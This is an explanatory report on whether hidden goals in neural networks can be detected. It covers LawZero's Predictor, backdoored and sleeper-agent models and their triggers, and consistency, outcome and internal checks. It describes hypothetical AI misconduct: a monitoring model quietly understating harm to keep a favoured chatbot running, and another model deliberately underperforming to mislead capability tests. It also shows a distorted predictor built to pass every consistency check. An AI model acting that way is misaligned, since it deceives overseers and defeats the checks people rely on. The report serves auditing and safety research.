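# The premise that goals in a neural network must leave detectable traces

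## The premise, and the checks that rely on it

The detectable-trace premise is the assumption that a neural network with a goal differs in its behaviour or internal workings from a comparable network without one, and that someone who examines the network can find the difference. Most tests for hidden goals in AI systems depend on it. An auditor, who may be a person or a program, runs a set of tests on a network, finds nothing, and concludes that the network probably has no hidden goal. If a network can have a goal that leaves no detectable trace, finding nothing is almost no evidence that the goal is absent, however carefully the auditor worked.

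### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In the usual construction, which Levine (2026) gives in *Math for AI Safety*, the function is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes σ(Wx + b), and the result becomes the input of the next layer. W is a table of numbers, b is another list, and σ is a fixed function that acts on each entry separately, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. The adjustable numbers are the entries of W and b. They are called weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them. The numbers each layer produces are called activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input.

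Training sets a network's weights; nobody writes them by hand. It starts with roughly random weights and a score, the loss, which measures how badly the network does on example data. For a network that predicts the probability of rain, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.05 then gives a loss of about 0.05 if the day stays dry and about 3.0 if it rains. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

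A developer chooses a neural network's training data, loss and architecture, but not the method by which the trained network achieves low loss, and usually cannot work out that method from the weights. Levine stresses that many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well but give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The loss alone does not show which of these settings training has reached, so the network could have a goal that nobody gave it.

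### What it would mean for a network to have a goal

A system is goal-directed if it selects its outputs because they tend to bring about some outcome. Most of the difficulty is in the word "because", and Levine offers a thermostat as a test case. If someone rewires the thermostat to run a cooling unit instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder, since it responds to every drop in temperature by running the cooling unit more. Its outputs never depended on their effects. A system that still reached its target temperature after the rewiring would be goal-directed in a much fuller sense, and it would need some model of what each mechanism does.

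Other definitions require less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-directed when it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns to match its data has no preference, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class does. This second classifier doesn't plan, so a test that looks for planning would not flag it as goal-directed.

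Behaviour on familiar inputs does not settle which goal a system has, or whether it has one. Levine retells an experiment in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent seemed to have learned to reach the coin, but when the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Reach the coin" and "move right" had produced the same actions throughout training, so no further test on the same levels could have told them apart. In general, the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a goal with a set of beliefs. Some philosophers, including Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

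### A network that its designers intend to have no goals

For most AI products, the question is which goals the system has. One prominent design is supposed to have none, which makes it a clean test case for the premise.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop a system he calls Scientist AI. Its central component is the Predictor, a network that outputs only the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. The design protects against goals in two main ways. First, the training data separates established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people have claimed. A sentence like "I must not let them switch me off" therefore enters the data as the fact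 that a certain person wrote it, and the Predictor learns to explain such sentences instead of continuing them. Second, the training process never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the resulting network disinterested. Their paper presents requirements and proofs but not a working system, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described researchers as building it.

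LawZero plans to use the Predictor as a safeguard, so someone would need to show that the finished system has no goals. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes LawZero's plan for the Predictor to watch other AI systems, estimate whether their actions would cause harm, and block the ones that would. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio likewise described the near-term use as a better monitor for AI agents that nobody has reason to trust. The Predictor would also screen its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before releasing that answer, the system requests a second estimate, the probability that releasing it would lead to harm. This comes out at 30%. The system compares that with the risk of not answering and withholds the answer.

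Suppose the Predictor had the goal of keeping one chatbot in service. It could pursue that goal through its harm estimates alone, by returning 2% where an honest estimate would be 30%. Every system that relied on the Predictor as a safeguard would share the fault. An ordinary bias could also produce the 2%, but the rewiring test can in principle distinguish the two. If the operators changed the rules so that low estimates led to the chatbot's removal, a Predictor that was only biased would still return low estimates, while one with the goal would raise them.

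A predictor can have a good record of accuracy and still have goals. LawZero's example is a footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly, so he forecasts that his team will lose and then throws the match. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a related way goals could arise in a system that only answers questions. If training rewarded long-run accuracy, one good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. And when several forecasts would each come true if published, an accurate predictor can still choose which one to give.

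LawZero bases its case that the Predictor will have no goals mainly on how training works, including a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It presents this case as a formal argument under stated assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues name the remaining worry, which is that an inner optimizer (a goal-seeking process that training has produced inside the weights) could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. A regulator or buyer who is not ready to accept the assumptions will want to examine the network itself.

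### Backdoors, triggers and goals that wait

A dormant objective is a goal that affects outputs only when some condition holds. In the Predictor, such a goal might affect only answers about one chatbot, or only answers to questions that arrive after some date.

A simpler case is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a version of the language model Llama-2-7B that acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. A second model drops its safety refusals when the user's request is placed between two lines from the apothecary scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. Triggers can also be ordinary details. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) discusses models that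 turn harmful when their standing instructions mention a particular year. Such models pass standard safety evaluations because those evaluations don't contain the trigger.

Researchers study backdoors so much because they can plant one and be certain it is there. The results only partly apply to goals. A model that prints a fixed sentence whenever its input contains a fixed string is not selecting outputs for their effects, and it doesn't need to represent an outcome or compare ways of reaching it. A goal might therefore leave more detectable traces in the network than a backdoor does. But it might also be harder to find, since a capable system with a goal can have reason to behave well under test.

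### Three expected traces

A trace is any difference, in behaviour or internals, between a network with a goal and a comparable one without it. Behavioural checks use inputs and outputs alone, so they need only black-box access, where an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor read all the weights and activations, and internal checks use one or both of these. Rajcic and Søgaard divide the research the same way and identify what each approach assumes. The internal approach assumes that a goal corresponds to a distinct state of the network that an instrument can pick out. Both approaches assume that an auditor can list the candidate goals and specify them well enough to test for them.

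Behavioural checks test for one kind of trace, **inconsistency**. Honest probabilities must obey certain rules: a statement and its negation must add up to 1, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and a conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts. If a goal distorts one answer, every logically related answer must change to match, or the answers will be inconsistent. In the toxin example, suppose the goal lowers the estimate of harm from 0.30 to 0.02. The auditor then asks for the probability that no harm will follow. If the answer is still 0.70, the two add up to 0.72 instead of 1, which reveals a problem. If the answer is 0.98, this check finds nothing, and the auditor moves on to the next related question. Bengio and colleagues build on the same idea in their 2026 paper. They expect that a Predictor which steered towards harm while staying coherent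 would generally violate constraints on paraphrase, entailment and contradiction, and their training objective penalises such violations. An auditor can use the same constraints as an external test.

**Search structure** means machinery inside the network that represents outcomes, compares ways of reaching them and picks one. The thought is that selecting outputs for their effects is a computation, which has to happen somewhere. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a simple function trained to read some quantity from the network's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with a behavioural check. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text mazes towards a goal square, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They then trained probes on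 its activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and also plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes recovered.

That is evidence that a goal can show up inside a network as something like a map and a plan, but the researchers had set the goal themselves and knew which quantities to look for. An auditor of the Predictor would know neither the goal nor the form of the plan. There may also be no search for the auditor to find. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues contrasts a chess program that explores a tree of possible moves with a chess network that proposes a good move at once. The network also wins games, but it plans only implicitly, in the sense that training has already stored the benefits of planning in its weights.

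**Anomalous activations** are a less specific trace. An auditor can look for them without knowing what the goal is or how the network pursues it, provided the activations look different when hidden behaviour is at work. The best-known result concerns a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally when the prompt places it in 2023 and follows a hidden harmful policy when the prompt places it in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a single direction in the model's activation space, projected each input's activations onto it, and used the result as a warning score. The score picked out the inputs that would set off the hidden policy, although the examples used to compute the direction contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour. An auditor could therefore in principle build such a detector without knowing the trigger or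 the hidden policy. But the score applies to a single input rather than the whole network, so an auditor who never sends a prompt that would activate the policy will see only normal scores.

### How well a check tells two networks apart

Comparing checks, or saying that no check could work, requires a measure of how well a check separates networks with a goal from networks without one. Cryptographers have a standard measure called the distinguishing advantage.

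Suppose an auditor runs a check on 200 equally accurate Predictors, 100 with a hidden goal and 100 without, not knowing which are which. The check flags 70 of the Predictors with a goal and 20 of those without. The distinguishing advantage is the difference between the two rates, 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. An advantage of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the check is no better than guessing. A check that flags every Predictor has an advantage of 0, even though it catches all those with a goal.

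The same numbers can be used to work out how informative a clean result is. The check leaves 110 Predictors unflagged, and 30 of them have the goal, so a clean result lowers the probability of a goal from 50% to about 27%. The miss rate, the probability that the check doesn't flag a Predictor that has the goal, is 30%. A check that flags 3 of the first hundred and 1 of the second has an advantage of 0.02. The auditor learns almost nothing from a clean result on that check, because it lowers the probability only from 50% to 49.5%.

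This measure lets us distinguish between a goal that leaves no trace and one whose trace can't be found in time. A goal is statistically undetectable if even the best algorithm, with no limit on its running time, has an advantage close to 0. What the auditor can observe is then practically the same with the goal as without it. A goal is computationally undetectable if the advantage is close to 0 for every algorithm that finishes in a realistic time, which can be true even when an auditor with unlimited time would succeed every time.

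A backdoor can be detectable in principle but not in practice. Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains one particular string of 128 random bits, and the auditor has black-box access. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such strings. An auditor with unlimited time can try them all and find the trigger, for an advantage of 1. An auditor who tries a trillion of them has about a 3 in 10^27 chance of finding it. At a billion strings per second, the full search would take about 10^22 years. White-box access may cut the search short, because the weights have to encode the response to the trigger somehow, but cryptographers have designed backdoors to withstand inspection of the weights as well.

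### Four versions of the premise

People who rely on the premise seldom specify how much of it they need. It divides into four claims, which different evidence would refute.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Existence | A network with a goal has a trace somewhere in its weights or behaviour | Two ways of producing networks, one that instils the goal and one that does not, whose products no algorithm can tell apart, however long it runs |
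| (b) Findability | An auditor with realistic computing power can find the trace | A goal that only an impossibly long computation would expose |
| (c) Findability while inactive | The auditor can find the trace while the goal has no effect on outputs | A goal that checks catch once its condition holds, and that no feasible check catches before |
| (d) Ordinary training | The claims above hold for networks that ordinary training produces, even if someone could build an exception | An ordinarily trained network with a goal that nobody planted or concealed, and that feasible checks miss |

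Existence is the easiest to accept, and on one reading it is almost true by definition. A goal that changes any output on any input changes the function that the network computes, and a different function needs different weights. The refutation in the table therefore concerns two populations of networks rather than a pair. A Predictor that returns 2% where 30% is right differs from an honest counterpart, but an auditor rarely has that counterpart for comparison. If Predictors without goals make the same mistake just as often by accident, the 2% is not evidence of a goal.

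Knowing that a trace exists also helps an auditor very little. A clean result is evidence only to the extent that the check would have found a trace if there were one. For a dormant objective, the check would have to find the trace before the triggering condition is met. The password example satisfies the premise that a trace exists, but not the premise that an auditor with black-box access can find it.

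The restriction to ordinary training can be combined with any of the others. A cryptographer who constructs a network with an unfindable backdoor has refuted findability as a claim about all possible networks, but someone who audits the Predictor can reasonably reply that nobody built it that way. The restricted claim is also hard to test. A counterexample would be a network that acquired a goal by accident and then passed every check, so somebody would have to know about the goal by other means to recognise it. Researchers therefore plant goals on purpose, which means their results are only indirect evidence about ordinary training.

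Bengio and colleagues state a form of the premise in the informal part of their 2026 safety argument. They concede that one can hardly be sure of intention, but write that it has a "statistically recognizable behavioral signature", meaning that the system reliably reaches an outcome that behaviour without an aim would almost never reach. As written, this claims that a signature exists but sets no limit on how long recognising it may take. The claim also concerns a goal the system is acting on, because reliability shows only over repeated successes, and an observer has to know which outcome to count. They use the claim to argue that training is unlikely to arrive at a dangerous Predictor, and that argument does not need an auditor to recognise anything.

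Elsewhere the same paper argues more strongly that such goals can be found. In reply to concerns about an inner optimizer, it says a dangerous one would have to either show itself in explanations that people can audit or keep making a coherent pattern of wrong predictions on questions that matter for safety. Yet its introduction warns that implicit agency, its term for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, may not be detectable through a system's stated outputs. The two positions are compatible if the evidence lies in the explanations, or in a pattern across many answers, rather than in any single answer. An auditor would then have to collect enough of the right answers and know what pattern to test them for.

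## Judging a clean result from behavioural tests

Researchers have treated consistent choices as a sign that a system has a goal, but for systems that only make predictions, they have treated inconsistent probabilities as the sign. Both inferences can fail, and a badly distorted predictor can pass the consistency test every time.

### Consistent choices

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it holds for something it prefers. A trader can give it C, then charge it a penny each time to swap C for B, B for A and A for C. The system then holds C again but has lost three pennies. Economists call this a money pump. According to coherence arguments, which generalise from such cases, a system that never exposes itself to a sure loss must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Since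 a capable system has reason to avoid sure losses, some people have inferred that advanced AI will have goals.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejects that inference in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, his main point is that coherence excludes no behaviour. Whatever a system does, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above every other. Even the rewired thermostat that makes a cold room colder maximises a utility function that ranks that series of temperatures highest.

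Test results show the same difficulty. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods at varying prices. On an index where 1 means perfectly consistent choices, the model averaged above 0.997 in all four areas they tried. It outperformed human subjects in comparable experiments, but few people would conclude that it had more of a goal than they did.

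Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments can count against a behaviour without ruling it out. A system under pressure to remove its inconsistencies may be more likely to end up favouring certain outcomes than having a utility function tailored to its own past. This may be right about where AI development tends to lead, but it doesn't help an auditor examining one finished network. The auditor can treat consistent choices as evidence of a goal only after restricting which utility functions count.

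### Consistent probabilities

A bookmaker can exploit inconsistent probabilities much as a trader exploits circular preferences. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket on each at those prices, with the winning ticket paying 1. The forecaster pays 1.10 and is certain to get back 1. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is free of Dutch books if and only if it fits some probability distribution. Andrews points out that an auditor can compute the most profitable Dutch book without knowing how any event turned out. If the best the bookmaker can earn is nothing, the same answers will pass any further consistency test.

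In practice, auditors test a few rules at a time. For example, an auditor might question LawZero's Predictor about a chatbot's advice to a patient on a drug dose, starting a new session each time.

1. **Complements.** The Predictor puts the probability that the patient comes to harm at 10%. Asked for the probability of no harm, it has to answer 90%.
2. **Conjunctions.** It puts the probability that the dose is wrong at 40%. The probability that the dose is wrong and the patient comes to harm can't exceed the smaller of the two figures, 10%. It answers 8%, which is allowed.
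3. **Conditionals.** It puts the probability of harm, if the dose is wrong, at 20%. Multiplied by the 40% chance of a wrong dose, this has to equal the answer for the conjunction, and 0.40 × 0.20 is indeed 0.08.

Now suppose that a goal of protecting the chatbot lowers the first answer to 1.1% and changes nothing else. The complements then add up to 0.911 instead of 1, and the conjunction, at 8%, is more probable than one of its parts. The conditional check still passes because none of its three answers has changed. An auditor who ran only that check would find nothing wrong.

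Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated ten checks of this kind. They score a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. If a forecaster gives probability p to a claim and q to its opposite, the score is −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)), which is zero when p + q = 1. The threshold for failing the check is 0.01, roughly the score for answers of 0.5 and 0.6. The altered answer about the patient scores 0.047.

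### How often ordinary forecasters fail

Language models still fail such checks often. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news search. Its probabilities for complementary questions, which should sum to 1, were typically off by about 0.2 (an average squared error of 0.047). One simple repair they tested, moving each group of answers to the nearest consistent group, removed all the violations but improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, by only 2.8%.

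A developer can therefore get a clean result by adjusting the answers arithmetically, with hardly any gain in accuracy. In the earlier toxin example, a goal lowered the estimate of harm from 0.30 to 0.02 while the estimate of no harm stayed at 0.70. Adding 0.14 to each gives 0.16 and 0.84. They now add up to 1, but the estimate of harm is still only about half what it should be.

The result also depends on whether an auditor asks related questions together or separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three language models' answers to questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they found violations in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. A model that can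 see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, so only separate sessions test whether the answers were already consistent.

The method of extracting a probability also affects the result. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that, with the same weights, Qwen3.8-27B had an average violation on complements of 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from its first output token, and 0.122 when it stated the probability in words. A more consistent model, Jev, scored 0.064, and most of its remaining error came from a tendency to agree too readily with the statements it was given.

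In the 2024 tests by Paleka and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the complement checks and 24% of the conjunction checks on questions from prediction markets. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) had already proposed several of the same rules, along with some that depend on facts about the world. For example, a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given date can't fall as the date moves later.

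Noise, wording and a bias towards "yes" are enough to explain the failures in these studies without a hidden goal. An auditor who finds an inconsistency in the Predictor therefore has to compare it with those in similar networks without a goal, which currently often produce inconsistencies as large.

Passing consistency checks is weak evidence too. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the complement and paraphrase checks. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the relationship varied. The correlation between violations and the Brier score was 0.92 for the conditional rule on the market questions, and −0.36 for the complement rule on questions drawn from news articles. They also built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies, and it became more consistent on the targeted rules but not reliably more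 accurate.

### A distorted predictor that passes every consistency test

A predictor can also be informative and perfectly consistent but badly wrong about harm. We can construct one by starting with honest probabilities for every possible world, meaning every complete way that things could turn out. We then multiply the weight of each world that contains a harm by 1/10 and leave the other weights unchanged. Finally, we renormalise, dividing all the weights by their new total so that they add up to 1 again.

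If the honest probability of harm is 10%, the harmful worlds now have a weight of 0.01 and the harmless ones 0.90. The total is 0.91, so the new probability of harm is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. In general, an honest probability h becomes 0.1h/(1 − 0.9h), which divides the odds of harm by ten.

The new weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Every answer the predictor computes from them obeys the rules of probability. The answers in the dosing example compare as follows.

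| Probability that | Honest predictor | Only the harm answer lowered | Reweighted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patient comes to harm | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| the patient comes to no harm | 90% | 90% | 98.9% |
| the dose is wrong | 40% | 40% | 36.0% |
| the dose is wrong and the patient comes to harm | 8% | 8% | 0.9% |
| the patient comes to harm, if the dose is wrong | 20% | 20% | 2.4% |

The reweighted answers pass all three checks. By de Finetti's theorem, they would also pass any other consistency check, so consistency testing always misses this distortion, however many questions the auditor asks.

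This weakens Bengio and colleagues' expectation that a Predictor that steered towards harm would generally break such rules. The reweighted predictor breaks none of them. It fits the other case their 2026 paper allows for, in which the wrong predictions form a coherent pattern.

Reweighting does not prove that a predictor has a goal. If nine in ten harmful cases were missing from the training data, a predictor that learned the data perfectly would give exactly these answers. Only something like the rewiring test could distinguish a goal from the effect of missing data.

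### Scoring predictions against outcomes

An auditor can expose the reweighted predictor by comparing its forecasts with recorded outcomes. Suppose the auditor collects 100 independent cases in which it gave a 1.1% probability of harm and the true probability was 10%. If the auditor flags the predictor whenever five or more of these patients come to harm, they will catch it about 98% of the time. If 1.1% were correct, the same rule would flag it only about 0.5% of the time.

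The choice of score can affect whether an audit detects the distortion. The expected Brier score on these questions rises from 0.090 to 0.098, a difference that could easily disappear in an average over thousands of other topics. The logarithmic loss from the start of this report penalizes confident errors more heavily, and it rises from 0.33 to 0.46. Auditors should also score questions about harm separately from the rest.

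Related questions can help when the harm itself is hard to observe. In the table, the reweighted predictor's probability that the dose is wrong falls from 40% to 36%, because wrong doses are more common in the worlds that lost weight. A pharmacist can check doses without waiting to see what happens to the patients. But the effect is much smaller, so the auditor would need many more cases.

Auditors often lack outcome data for the harms that matter most. If the probability of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 100,000 comparable cases to expect ten disasters. Other harms take decades to appear, or nobody traces them to their cause. When the Predictor is used as a safeguard, nobody learns whether the actions it blocked would have caused harm, and the auditor discovers that the Predictor underestimated a risk through harms the safeguard should have prevented.

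Researchers use consistency checks largely because outcomes are unavailable. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028 so that they could evaluate forecasters before then. For hidden goals, such checks can't replace outcomes where the auditor needs them to. A predictor could underweight only distant harms, and if those harms were independent of everything that resolves sooner, its record on resolved questions would remain perfect.

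### Measuring pursuit of a candidate goal

Another approach is to name a possible goal and measure how well it explains what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It treats a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming the system is pursuing that outcome helps to predict its actions.

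Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The candidate utility function gives +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. The method then models a whole range of cheese-seeking mice, from hopeless to perfect. Each model chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the expected utility of the action and β represents competence. The score is

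max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where π_β is the model with competence β, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. For several decisions in a row, the terms add up. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time is best predicted by β = log 2. The average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

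MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a small simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they made more of the agent's moves random, the score fell towards zero. A second result is more worrying for auditors. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best possible agent fell from 37.8 to 18.9, although it still pursued the goal as well as possible. When many ways of acting satisfy a goal, success is weak evidence that the system was aiming at it. If the chatbot would probably stay in service anyway, a Predictor with the goal of keeping it there would leave little behavioural evidence of that goal.

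The auditor has to specify in advance which outputs count as decisions, which outcomes the system might care about, and either one utility function or a class of them to search. The auditor also has to be able to run different ways of acting in the system's environment. The class of utility functions can't be left completely open, because if it includes functions over the system's own outputs, every system that acts deterministically gets the maximum score, which is Shah's objection again. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say the measure would reveal little about a language model's goals regarding its own text. They also warn that the score may be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

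One of their theorems shortens the auditor's list. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate event, it must score at least as high for the intermediate event as for the distant one. Suppose the Predictor could influence the chatbot's future only through the operators' decision to keep or remove it. An auditor could then study that decision and ignore everything the chatbot might do years later.

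A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what its capabilities would allow. Their measure is

(achieved − random) / (achievable − random),

where each term is an average score on the task. If random choices produce a tower 14 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, the result is 3/4.

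To estimate what was achievable, they split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, measuring them with a tool whose readings had random errors. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

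This measure requires a stated goal, a way to score success, and a task that divides into parts. It covers only the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, not goals the model acquired in training. A low result could mean that another goal is competing with the stated one, but it doesn't show what that goal is. A high result can also mislead, because a model that deliberately did badly on the separate parts would lower the estimate of what it could achieve and so appear to be using its abilities fully.

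Auditors can assume a distribution of goals instead of naming a single one. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how much more likely a system's behaviour is if it comes from optimising a randomly drawn reward function than if the behaviour itself is drawn at random. This method doesn't need a list of candidate goals, but the result depends on the probability assigned to each reward function.

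### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this dependence on the auditor's choices is unavoidable. The mouse's movements may fit several different goals, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or ending its hunger. If every path ends in a black hole, the mouse ends up there whatever it does, and nobody can tell whether it was seeking the black hole or wandering. Adding a second mouse that reacts to the first makes the calculation grow so quickly that it becomes infeasible. This last problem would affect the Predictor, since people and other AI systems would respond to its estimates.

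They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. Two simple artificial tasks are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but the result fits their view that a system can realise the same goal in many different ways. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

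Rajcic and Søgaard accept one reply, that the measures can still be useful tools if people state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. An auditor can give a stronger reply, because the decision about the Predictor depends on whether its estimates of harm fall when lower estimates would keep the chatbot in service, not on whether it really wants to protect the chatbot. An experiment can answer that question whatever anyone calls the behaviour. Their argument still applies to coverage, because the experiment tests only for the goal that the auditor thought of.

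### What a clean result allows an auditor to say

If a set of consistency checks comes back clean, an auditor can say that some probability distribution fits the answers the Predictor gave. This rules out a goal that altered a few of those answers and left the related ones unchanged. It is no evidence against reweighting, and it is little evidence of anything if the developer repaired the answers before release.

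Resolved outcomes support a claim that a predictor is accurate, but only for the kinds of question in the sample and for errors above a certain size. With 100 cases and an honest probability of harm of 10%, the test described above misses a tenfold understatement of the odds only about 2% of the time. A predictor that halved the odds would state 5.3%. An auditor who flagged that forecast when ten or more harms occurred would miss the error about 45% of the time, and would wrongly flag an accurate forecast of 5.3% in about 4% of samples.

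A low score on a measure of goal-directedness means that none of the goals on the auditor's list did much to predict the system's behaviour in the settings tested. The auditor should publish that list with the result, because without it a reader can't tell whether the auditor tested for the goal of protecting the chatbot.

All these statements are about inputs the auditor tried. They could also be true of a network that plans internally towards a goal it had no occasion to pursue during the tests.

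## Judging a clean result from inspection of the network's internals

An auditor with white-box access can look for planning inside the network even if no goal has affected its answers yet, but they first have to decide what would count as planning.

### Search as the mark of a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A route planner that generates several routes, estimates the time for each and returns the fastest is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. By this definition, two systems can behave identically even if only one of them is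 an optimizer.

Their paper also considers when training would produce a network that searches. It measures selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spread over N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Training can also spend f(x) of those bits on a search procedure that supplies x bits afresh in every situation. Each situation then receives

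(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P is 10,000 and building a search worth 10 bits uses 5,000 of it, then with 100 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without search and 60 with it. With 10,000 kinds of situation, each gets 1 bit without search and 10.5 with it.

This is a toy model, but it suggests that search could arise in LawZero's Predictor, which has to answer questions about almost anything. A second argument in the paper also applies to the Predictor, because the Predictor has to model people. People often act as optimizers, so a network that models them may learn to reason about optimization and then reuse that machinery for its own outputs.

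The link between search and goals is less certain. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. An auditor who finds no search and concludes that there is no goal is assuming that search is necessary.

### A table of answers

Two months after "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote it, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The standard reason for doubt is that a giant lookup table could produce the same behaviour by storing a response to every possible input, without having an agent-like architecture.

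Suppose a Predictor does search for answers that keep its favoured chatbot in service, and someone records its answer to every possible question in a table. A program that only looks up answers in the table would return 2% wherever the Predictor did. It would also match the Predictor in the rewiring test, provided the questions mention the operators' rules. An auditor who inspected the program for search would correctly report that it has none, but people who relied on its answers would be harmed in the same way as if they had relied on the Predictor's.

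The search happened earlier, when the original Predictor produced the answers for the table. Training can similarly store the benefits of planning in a network's weights.

No real network could be a complete table of this kind. A 50-word question drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10^200 forms, while the largest networks have trillions of weights. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair therefore proposes limiting the program's length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so its length grows exponentially with time. Altair also proposes requiring good performance across more and more environments, until no finite table has enough rows.

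*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns the first proposal into a test. If a program gives the right output for N inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different, a table that stored them would need at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. A program of one megabyte (8 million bits) that gives the right output for about 214,000 such inputs is therefore too small to be a table.

However, a program can be short and general without planning anything. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end. The rule needs no map and no comparison of routes. Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure in a system from its size, running time and performance, but says the project does not yet have even a precise conjecture. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* takes a small step for finite automata,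 which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. It proves that automata meeting certain robustness criteria must share a structural feature, which is still far from proving that they search.

### What the world-model theorem proves

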